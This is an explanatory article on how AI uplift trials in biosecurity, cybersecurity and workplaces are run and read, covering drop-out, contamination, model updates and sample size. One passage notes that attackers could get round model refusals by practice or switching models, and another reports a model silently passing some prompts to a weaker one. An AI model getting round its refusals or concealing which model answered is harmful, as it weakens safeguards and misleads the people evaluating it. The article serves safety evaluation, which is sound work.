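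Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025, or 156 hours in all. Most were undergraduates. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the trial, and everyone had four hours of AI training before being assigned to a group. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters did not hold the AI group back.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 5.2% of people did with AI and 6.6% did without it. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either arm finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

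A short calculation shows how little such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of an effect that large and a 70% chance of no effect. A real effect would go undetected 64% of the time, and a useless AI would correctly produce no significant benefit 95% of the time. After a non-significant result, the probability of a real effect is

(0.30 × 0.64) ÷ (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

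Partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

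The trial's length also affected what it could detect. On the cell-culture task, half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, while the control arm took until day 45 to reach the same proportion. When a trial has a fixed end, some of a difference in speed appears as a difference in success, because slower participants run out of time. With another two months, the control arm might have caught up on this task, which would have reduced the measured uplift. But more time might also have revealed a larger benefit on later work, since participants could not start one of the other core tasks until they had made progress with their cells.

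New models arrived too late to matter much. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. Confidence in the models fell in the AI arm and rose in the control arm, which could have mattered more. Disappointed AI users may have stopped asking for help that would have been useful, which would lower the measured benefit. Control participants who felt deprived might have tried less hard, which would raise the measured benefit, but both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout. Perhaps the models weren't the best way to learn this kind of work. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

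### Drop-out on the cell-culture task

Attendance was good for such a long trial, averaging 37 of the 39 sessions. Even so, 25 people missed too many sessions to count as regular attenders, including two in the AI arm who withdrew within 48 hours without using the AI.

On the cell-culture task, where 53 of the 77 people with AI and 42 of the 76 controls succeeded, Hong and colleagues counted everyone else as a failure, including people who had left. A safety evaluator would rather know what would have happened if everybody had kept coming. The answer is unknown for 11 people in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm, who attended irregularly and had not succeeded. Worst-case bounds show how much they could matter:

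| If they had all kept attending | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 21 would have succeeded | 69% | 55% | 14 points |
| All 21 would have succeeded | 83% | 68% | 15 points |
| Only the 10 controls would have succeeded | 69% | 68% | About 0 points |
| Only the 11 people with AI would have succeeded | 83% | 55% | 28 points |

The benefit of AI therefore lies between about 0 and 28 points, before allowing for chance. But the extremes are only possible if the people who stopped attending in one arm were completely different from those who stopped in the other. If all 21 people had the same chance of success, whatever that chance was, the estimate would move by only about one point. Chance is a bigger problem than drop-out, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to +28 points even if everyone who attended irregularly and had no success would have failed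 anyway.

Having or lacking AI may have affected who kept coming, which could have biased the statistically significant result among the 128 regular attenders (P = 0.025). Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success on this task, but the researchers couldn't use them to check whether similar people left each arm, because they gave the test at the end of the trial and only 127 people took it.

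The P value is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only chance differences in AI's favour. A two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, would give about 0.05. They also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one P value would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time. AI probably did help people with this task, but the figures for regular attenders add little evidence that it did.

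### Ten people and no significance test

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a task lasting about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one person without it succeeded. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four with AI and three without.

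With more time, the gap between AI users and controls halved from 40 percentage points to 20, but each arm had only five people, so the final gap was a difference of one person. If AI made no difference, a final result at least this favourable to AI would occur half the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which probably narrowed the final gap, because more controls than AI users had failed the first time.

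The pilot also shows how failure at one stage distorts comparisons at the next. Only three people with AI and one without reached the third day, because the others had already failed. All four succeeded at that day's work, so anyone who looked only at the third day would conclude that AI made no difference to it. The researchers recommend letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before, which would keep both groups complete.

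More controversially, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* advises giving up formal significance testing in uplift studies, because people's aptitude, temperament and motivation vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends that researchers instead collect detailed observations of how people use AI and where they get stuck. This is half right. Such observations can reveal problems that a significance test would not. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video kept telling people to press red buttons on equipment that had none. They also heard that o1's long answers slowed people down.

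Because people vary, researchers need to calculate what results chance could produce. The paper calls its results consistent with uplift, but they are equally consistent with no uplift. Small studies can avoid a misleading yes-or-no verdict by reporting the range of effects that fit their data, as Hong and colleagues did, alongside their observations.

The Los Alamos researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most controls can complete leaves little room for improvement. The risk is that such tasks may also be too hard for people with AI. In the larger trial, almost nobody in either group completed the core tasks, which left almost nothing to compare.

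### Biology at a computer

Studies of written and computer-based tasks have found much larger benefits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people, most without science degrees, worked through many problems over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

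Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, which is between three and four times as high. The headline result is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the headline claim.

Other written tests have had similar results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The biosecurity review concludes that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. This is plausible because a chatbot can write an answer but can't carry out an experiment. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, though, because when 55% of controls succeed,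 as on the cell-culture task, AI can't multiply the success rate by more than 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals to see how the benefit of AI changed during a session. On most of the problem sets, scores rose over time for people with AI and barely changed for people without it. A shorter session would therefore have understated the benefit.

The exception was the longest task, which had a 13-hour limit. People with AI scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the AI users' scores fell slightly as they went on. Both groups had received the key research paper, so AI could help less by finding information. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The study did test people for up to 13 hours, as it claims, but AI produced no measurable benefit on the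 longest task.

The results also suggest that novices had a lot left to learn about using AI, which is a large learning gap in the model of benefit over time. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 0.25 while the best AI model working alone scored 0.49, so the novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying its answers. A novice wouldn't have known which of several AI models was best, so this comparison exaggerates what practice alone could add. But the best AI model beat the people using AI on most of the problem sets where the researchers compared them.

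Low motivation may also have lowered the scores. Most of the people who did the written problems were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to trust that nobody cheated, but it also gives us reason to doubt that anyone tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a result can become out of date before it is published. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants, half of them with chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three simulated attacks of increasing difficulty. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated benefits were not statistically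 significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If they are right, giving up is part of what the study needs to measure. Suppose 60 of 100 novices with AI get past the first question, compared with 40 of 100 without it, and half of those who get past it in each group finish the attack. AI has raised completion from 20% to 30%. But a researcher who excluded everyone who gave up at the first question would find a completion rate of 50% in both groups and conclude that AI made no difference.

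Refusals also reduced the benefit of AI. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. Someone who practised for months might learn to avoid most refusals, or switch to a model that rarely refuses.

RAND published this trial on 28 May 2026. Less than a month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with 2025 chatbots had failed to solve the harder ones in eight hours. The RAND researchers used instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process got stuck.

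This second study included no novices, so Sperisen and colleagues are inferring that novices could do the same. The inference seems sound for anyone able to install the software, at least against undefended targets. The earlier trial correctly measured how much 2025 chatbots helped its participants, but it was a badly misleading guide to what novices could do by the time of publication. A longer trial with the same chatbots would not have revealed the change.

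*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which people could use an agent from the start. The task was penetration testing, in which people attack a computer network, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model that rarely refused such work. Everyone had eight hours. The researchers also ran the agent by itself.

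| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Drop-out is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference, because the results cover all 40 people, who would be paid 1,000 yuan only if they completed the study. Scoring each weakness separately also helped, because people who got only part of the way still provided evidence. In the RAND trial, by contrast, most of the evidence on the harder attacks was that everybody had failed.

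The last row of the table matters for safety evaluators who want to test AI alone instead of running human trials. The agent alone scored more points than the average person using it, but it never got into the internal network, while most people using it did. Testing only the agent would have missed that people could get in with its help. However, the agent was run alone only once, and another run might have gone further.

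Competitions offer more participants but less control over who they are. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which teams using AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than human-only teams. The analysis left out the 28% of human-only teams and 23% of AI teams that registered but never attempted a challenge. Counting them as failures would make AI's lead slightly larger, but the two kinds of team still wouldn't be comparable, because teams chose for themselves whether to use AI.

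### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics of these trials argue that novices were never the main danger. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had people with graduate training working in its biological weapons programme, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. People with some training can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. If companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they will recognise the danger late.

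The evidence on who gains most is mixed. In a 2024 test by OpenAI, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 among biologists with doctorates and 0.25 among students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its model than with the internet alone, although even the best plans had flaws. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants on the easiest attack. These results may differ because, according to the biosecurity review, specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, whereas experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in what they know. A test that records only whether people finish may miss a specialist's gain in speed.

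The usual defence of novice trials is that there are far more novices than experts. The expected number of additional successful attacks is

number of people who would try × increase in their chance of success

Suppose 1,000 novices would try for every trained biologist, and AI raises the biologist's chance of success by 5 percentage points. AI would then cause as many extra successes among novices if it raised their chance by only 0.005 points, or one in 20,000. Novices therefore matter even if AI helps each of them very little, but their number is a poor reason to rely on novice trials, because no trial could detect an effect that small. Trials with partly trained people are more likely to detect an effect that matters, although such people are harder to recruit and differ more from one another.

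Which of the two groups a person belongs to also depends on time. Active Site accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, but half of its participants were studying biological subjects. By the middle of the trial, regular attenders had spent nearly 80 hours in the laboratory, or about two full working weeks, so many of them would soon have had more experience than the entry limit allowed.

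## Would longer trials solve the problem?

Longer trials give novelty more time to fade and participants more time to learn to use AI, but they cause other problems. More participants drop out, developers have more time to change the model, and people in the control arm have more chances to use AI against the rules or pick up methods from those who have it.

### What extra weeks gain and lose

Two sources give a rough idea of the trade-off. In the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints (online connections through which other software uses a model) over more than four months. A statistical test flagged suspected changes on 29. The table assumes that drop-out and model changes continue at these rates and, as in the earlier invented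 example, that the learning gap takes six weeks to shrink to 37% of its first-day size.

| Length of trial | Learning gap left at the end | Participants lost | Endpoints changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 85% | 2% | 1% |
| 8 weeks | 26% | 16% | 7% |
| 16 weeks | 7% | 30% | 14% |
| 26 weeks | 1% | 44% | 22% |

Extending the trial from eight weeks to 26 closes the last quarter of the learning gap but nearly triples drop-out. The case for long trials is stronger if people learn slowly. If the gap took 26 weeks to shrink to 37% of its initial size, 74% of it would remain after eight weeks.

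The other columns are uncertain too. People who have stayed for eight weeks may be unusually committed, so later drop-out could be slower. 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with published weights, so chatbots such as ChatGPT may change at a different rate.

Forbidden use of AI by the control arm, which researchers call contamination, also tends to grow with time. It is easy to mistake for fading novelty, because

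measured uplift = (share of AI arm using AI − share of control arm using AI) × effect on users

A longer trial gives the control arm more time to start using AI, which can shrink the measured uplift. Suppose AI adds 20 points to the score of anyone who uses it, and everyone in the AI arm does. If 5% of the control arm uses it in the first month and 40% in the sixth, measured uplift falls from 19 points to 12, even though AI is just as useful. Detecting the smaller difference would take about two and a half times as many people. In Noy and Zhang's writing study, the control group was free to use ChatGPT afterwards, and the share using it at work rose by half between the two follow-up surveys.

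Hong and colleagues largely prevented contamination by blocking chatbots, messaging services and AI summaries in search results, and by putting the two arms in separate rooms. Only four of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI, each in no more than a quarter of their sessions. If everyone reported honestly, the control arm used AI in at most 1.3% of its sessions. But participants could use the study's tools only during the four-hour sessions, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks at home, whereas someone determined to make a virus could practise every evening. Few employers could enforce such rules for a year.

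### What researchers who run trials report

Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, approached 53 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, three of which the researchers did not expect to publish because of commercial or security concerns. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. At the drop-out rate assumed in the table, a trial of 110 people would have about 62 left after half a year.

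The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The team found many of its experts through recommendations, and only one expert worked at an AI company.

Several of the problems they described get worse with time. For example, people's skill with AI keeps changing outside the study. An interviewee warned that repeating a study with the same group six months later would not be a clean comparison, because participants would be more familiar with language models by then.

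Researchers also have to decide what help the control arm gets. Some studies allow only a basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. In a long trial, ordinary tools may also gain AI features. If a search engine adds AI summaries halfway through, researchers can block them and compare AI with an internet that few people still use, or leave them on and measure what the model adds to the AI that everyone already has. An economist estimating AI's total effect needs the first comparison, while an employer buying licences needs the second.

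One expert expected cheating to be far more common than in drug trials, because control patients probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. Suggested remedies include monitoring and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. But excluding them is another form of attrition, and if mostly struggling people cheated, it makes AI look less useful than it is. Paying for good results may not help either, because it encourages the control group to cheat as well as to try harder.

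### When the model changes during a trial

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that companies change the models they host, often without notice, to improve safety, cut costs or alter their infrastructure. It also describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the hidden instructions given to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

An update that reaches the whole AI arm on the same day leaves the comparison with the control arm valid but changes what it measures. For example, if people spend five weeks with a model that adds 10 points and three weeks with a better one that adds 30, the average uplift is

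(5 × 10 + 3 × 30) ÷ 8 = 17.5 points

This is a fair estimate of the benefit of eight weeks' access to whatever the company offered, which is roughly what a subscriber buys. But it doesn't isolate the effect of either model, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the newer one is safe to release.

New models released during a trial don't always make much difference. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' computer-based biology study, and they made it available to participants. Only 11% used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

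Updates that reach only some people are a bigger problem. Paskov and colleagues regard them as a threat to internal validity, because participants no longer all receive the same treatment. Random assignment still protects the comparison between the arms, but that comparison now measures the average effect of a mixture of versions. Comparing people within the AI arm is riskier. If the keenest users switch to a new version first, their better results may be due to their enthusiasm rather than the new version.

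The version of the model that answers can even depend on the question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that organisations testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that they could not readily tell which model had answered. In a safety trial, people who asked about the most dangerous steps might get the weakest help without anyone noticing. Regulators have a similar difficulty. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

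### Using AI now and using it later

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse two questions. One is how well people can use AI for a task today. The other is how well they could use the same model in a few years, once everyone has become better at using AI. Safety evaluators often want to know the second, but a trial measures the first.

A longer trial solves only part of the problem. It gives each participant more practice, but over several years people also benefit from published advice, colleagues and tools that outside developers build around a model. A trial that isolates its participants to prevent contamination excludes most of this help. The long-term benefit matters most for models with published weights, because people can keep using them indefinitely, whereas a company can retire a model it hosts.

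### Trials are slower than releases

Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers on the biology trial, described the practical difficulties in a post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, so a trial like this can't be finished in time.

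Most of that year was spent on work other than the trial, such as designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. Doubling the trial to 16 weeks would have added only two months. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of people with the skills to organise them. Money matters less, since two well-known sets of biology test questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create.

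Righetti proposes running a detailed trial about every six months, and testing each new model in between with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The trials would show how benchmark scores relate to what people can do with a model. For example, if a model that scored 60% gave an uplift of 5 points and one that scored 80% gave 15, a model that scored 70% might give about 10.

The plan's weakness is that a new model often scores higher than any model in an earlier trial. Companies would then have to extrapolate for the most capable models, where mistakes matter most. Righetti also notes that AI already beats experts on most biology benchmarks, so a high score is no longer good evidence of how dangerous a model is.

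### When a late result is still useful

A trial that finishes after a model's release can still prevent harm if the company can act on the result. A company that hosts its model can tighten the safeguards, and Righetti argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Tightening safeguards after release doesn't work for a model with published weights, or when even a few months of exposure could be disastrous. Safeguards can also take months to develop, so Righetti recommends building them before a trial shows that they are needed.

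Late results can also improve judgements about later models. The biology trial showed how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Seeing other people's answers can produce agreement by itself, so the trial may not explain all of this change. The forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Making such predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away an alarming result.

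The records of a trial can stay useful after its main result is out of date. More than a year after the biology trial ended, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the AI arm's conversations and lab notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

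Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. Their finding required no new participants, but only a new trial can show how much better people would do with the improved advice.

### Alternatives to one long trial

| Approach | Problems it reduces | Problems it leaves |
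|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials | Drop-out, model updates and contamination | Novelty and slow learning |
| Repeated trials with new participants | Out-of-date results, and drop-out if each round is short | Novelty and inexperience in every round, and changes in people's general skill with AI between rounds |
| Staggered workplace rollouts | Novelty, slow learning, and confusion between experience and model updates | Exchange of methods, private use of AI, and the eventual loss of the control arm |

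Short, intensive trials, which METR has also proposed for programmers, work best if learning depends on hours of practice, because participants can then learn just as much with fewer model updates during the trial. The 156 hours of the biology trial would fit into four ordinary working weeks, but the cells would still need the same amount of time to grow.

Many safety trials are far shorter than four weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial by only one of seven AI companies. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In a later exercise, Anthropic had teams of two spend 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked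 without it, so the size of the benefit is known only from their estimate. Short trials also don't necessarily test the final product. Participants in Anthropic's studies of Mythos 5 generally used an earlier version, which the company considered representative.

Repeated trials keep up with new models, but random variation makes it hard to see whether uplift has changed. On the cell-culture task in the biology trial, the estimated uplift had a standard error of about 7.8 percentage points. For the difference between two trials of that size to be statistically significant, it would have to be at least

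1.96 × √2 × 7.8 ≈ 22 points

A rise in uplift could also come from better models or from people getting better at using AI. Including an old model in every round would help separate the two. If the old model's uplift rises from 10 points to 14 and the new model's is 22, then 4 points of the 12-point increase come from changes in people or their circumstances and 8 from the better model. Righetti says adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants, and suggests a continuous trial that keeps enrolling new people as models come out.

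Recruitment may limit how much longer trials can help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers invited more than 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and the study ended with 527 usable teams.

Staggered rollouts can follow ordinary use for the longest time, and people may be more willing to wait for AI than to go without it for a whole trial. Having everyone in an office start at the same time limits how much early and late starters share tips, but it requires more participants because people in the same office tend to get similar results.

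A staggered rollout allows a comparison with unaided work only until the last group gets AI. Measuring the effect of a full year's use would require some staff to wait a year, but Microsoft and Accenture both gave their control groups Copilot much sooner. Safety evaluators can rarely use staggered rollouts. Firms that test their clients' computer networks could stagger their employees' access to AI, but there is no equivalent workplace for novices trying to make a virus.

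## How should uplift studies be designed and read?

A staggered rollout is usually the best design for a workplace study, because researchers can observe ordinary use for months and people only have to wait for AI. Researchers can reduce many of the remaining problems by making certain decisions before the rollout starts.

### A workplace study, step by step

Suppose an insurer employs 600 claims handlers in 60 teams of ten and is deciding whether to pay for an AI assistant for the next two years. Its researchers first decide to measure how offering the assistant, compared with using only the current software, affects the number of claims a handler settles correctly per paid hour, averaged over the fourth to sixth months of use. The average includes handlers who ignore the assistant, since the insurer would pay for their licences too.

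*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for reporting results that is just as useful for planning a study. The template has blanks for the people and task, the kind of access to AI, the estimated change and its confidence interval, the comparison, the study period, and the limits beyond which the result needs more evidence. If researchers can't fill in everything but the estimate and its interval before they start, they haven't decided what they are measuring.

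The researchers then record everyone's output for four weeks and ask about their experience with AI. They do this before anyone knows who will get the assistant first, because excitement or disappointment about the order could affect the figures. Afterwards, they randomly choose when each team starts. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals makes it harder for people with the assistant to pass on what they learn to people without it.

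| Teams | January to March | April to June | From July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | Practice with the assistant | Main measurement with the assistant | Assistant |
| Next 20 | No assistant | Practice with the assistant | Assistant |
| Last 20 | No assistant | Main measurement without the assistant | Assistant |

The main comparison is between the first 20 teams and the last 20, from April to June. By then the first teams have had three months of practice. If the novelty effect and the learning gap shrink at the rates in the earlier invented example, almost no novelty effect remains, and the learning gap averages about 5% of its original size. Comparing the first and middle groups in early April shows whether experience matters.

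The researchers should still publish the results from the practice period, because the insurer has to pay for a slow start. If output falls by 5% for three months and then rises to 10% above normal for the other 21, the average gain over two years is

(3 × −5% + 21 × 10%) ÷ 24 ≈ 8%

The researchers ask the supplier to keep the model, its hidden instructions and its safety filters unchanged until July. If the supplier refuses, they record which version produced each answer. The insurer might object that it would never use a six-month-old model. To address this, the researchers could give the newest version to a random half of the teams in July, which would show how much an upgrade adds.

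People with an assistant may pick the claims it handles well, so software allocates claims at random from a common queue. A claim that a handler passes to someone else counts as unfinished. Programmers and others who choose their own work can instead commit to a list of tasks before researchers randomly choose which ones allow AI. But they may leave tasks off the list, as many did in METR's second experiment. Having a manager draw the tasks from the ordinary backlog is safer.

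The researchers measure output every week, using the same definition each time. In June they also ask everyone to settle a set of standard claims without AI, to find out whether months of using the assistant have changed people's unaided skill.

Participants hired for a study have more reason to drop out than salaried staff do, and the way researchers pay them can cause differential attrition, where one arm loses more people than the other. Suppose a task pays a flat $100 and takes two hours with AI and four without. Participants in the AI arm earn $50 an hour and those in the control arm earn $25, so the control participants have more reason to leave. Hourly pay removes this difference but rewards slow work. A reasonable compromise is hourly pay plus a bonus for finishing, which is the same in both arms and doesn't depend on the quality of the result.

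Finally, the researchers keep collecting outcomes from people who drop out. A handler who stops using the assistant or ignores the surveys still settles claims, and the researchers include those claims in the analysis. They can pay someone who resigns to do the standard claims before leaving, and ask in an exit interview whether having or lacking the assistant affected the decision.

### How many people to enrol

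Suppose the smallest effect worth detecting is 0.4 standard deviations, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × (z + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4²

The 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance, and z depends on how strict the test is. It is 1.96 for the usual threshold of P below 0.05 and 2.81 for a threshold of 0.005. This gives 99 people per group with the usual threshold. Three adjustments make the number more realistic:

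- **Drop-out.** Divide by one minus the share expected to leave. If 8% leave, the divisor is 0.92. Adding 8% to the original number is a common mistake that leaves the study slightly short, and the error grows with drop-out. A study that needs 200 people and expects to lose 30% must enrol 286, because enrolling 260 would leave only 182.
- **People who don't use the AI.** If 90% of the AI arm uses the assistant and nobody in the control arm does, the average effect falls to 90% of its size among users. The required number depends on the square of the effect, so divide by 0.9², or 0.81.
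- **Teams.** Colleagues tend to get similar results, so ten people in one team provide less information than ten unconnected people. If 5% of the variation in output is between teams, multiply by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45.

| People needed in each group | P below 0.05 | P below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustments | 99 | 167 |
| After allowing for 8% drop-out | 107 | 181 |
| After also allowing for 10% non-use | 132 | 224 |
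| After also allowing for teams | 191 | 324 |

The insurer has 200 people in each group, enough for the usual threshold but not the stricter one. Using the records to adjust for each handler's output before the study can reduce the number required. If that output has a correlation of 0.7 with later output, the required number falls by roughly half, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

Enrolling extra people makes up for the lost precision but doesn't remove any bias from drop-out. Suppose the outcome is passing or failing a test, and 8% of results are missing in each arm. The worst-case bounds explained earlier are then 8 + 8 = 16 points wide. If the people who remain show a gap of g points, the true effect could be anywhere from

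0.92 × g − 8 to 0.92 × g + 8

A gap of 10 points is therefore compatible with any effect from 1.2 to 17.2 points, before allowing for chance. Recruiting more people would not narrow this range. If about half the participants pass, it would take more than 13,000 people in each arm just to show that the lower end is above zero.

Following up the missing people works much better. Halving the missing share to 4% narrows the range to 5.6–13.6 points. Researchers can also work out in advance how much drop-out they can tolerate. If both arms lose the same share of people, the lower end of the range stays above zero only if that share is smaller than g ÷ (100 + g), where g is the gap in points. The limit is about 9% for a gap of 10 points and less than 5% for a gap of 5.

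### What changes when the question is danger

A safety evaluator wants to know what a trained and motivated person could do, so training replaces much of the practice period. The specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* warned that training only the AI arm may teach those participants some biology or point them to useful methods, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Training both arms avoids this. Researchers could also require everyone to pass a test of AI skills on harmless tasks before assigning them to an arm, so that people who fail leave before they can bias the comparison.

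The AI arm should have the help a determined attacker could get, such as a model without safeguards and easy-to-use software. Letting people check one model's answers against another's may improve their results further, but it doesn't suit a company that needs to assess a single model. Several specialists had seen participants use AI less than expected, and some had seen people rely on AI and forget they could also search the internet.

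The control arm is hard to define. Some studies try to give it the internet as it was in 2023, before AI-written pages and search summaries became common, but nobody can recreate that internet exactly. Shared equipment can also link results that are supposed to be independent. If one participant contaminates a laboratory hood, the next person to use it may lose their samples too.

Real attackers may be highly motivated, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests paying participants a suitable hourly wage, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses also give participants a reason to cheat, so researchers may need to provide computers that record what they do.

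The most successful participants matter as much as the average, since one capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. But comparing the best person in each arm is unfair if the arms differ in size. Even if AI made no difference, the best of 12 people would on average score about a third of a standard deviation higher than the best of six. A fairer method is to decide before the study what level of performance would be dangerous, then compare the share of each arm that reaches it.

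Employers should also look at the lower bound, and safety evaluators at the upper bound. In the example with 8% missing, an employer might ask whether the assistant would be worth buying if it added only 1.2 points, while a safety evaluator should ask whether the model would be safe to release if it added 17.2.

Claims that a model gives no dangerous help need their own statistical test. The guidelines for AI trials suggest equivalence testing, in which researchers first state the largest effect they could tolerate and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. In the main result of the biology trial, 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without, and Active Site concluded that there was some reason to think AI had no large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs up to a benefit of about 7 percentage points, which rules out a jump to 30% or 40% but not a doubling of the control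 arm's success rate.

### The published standards

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, contains 33 guidelines. Several of them deal with time and drop-out:

| Guideline | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| 13, compliance | Track who really uses AI, with logs or screen recordings, and make intention-to-treat the main analysis |
| 25, causes | Identify and address novelty effects, reactions to being observed, and differences in motivation |
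| 29, sensitivity checks | Test whether the result depends on missing data, learning, the order of tasks or changes to the AI |
| 31, withdrawal | Interview people who leave and compare the patterns between arms |
| 32, monitoring | Track drop-out in each arm during the study and decide in advance what level would trigger a review or a pause |
| 33, baseline | Measure skill, motivation and experience with AI before assignment |

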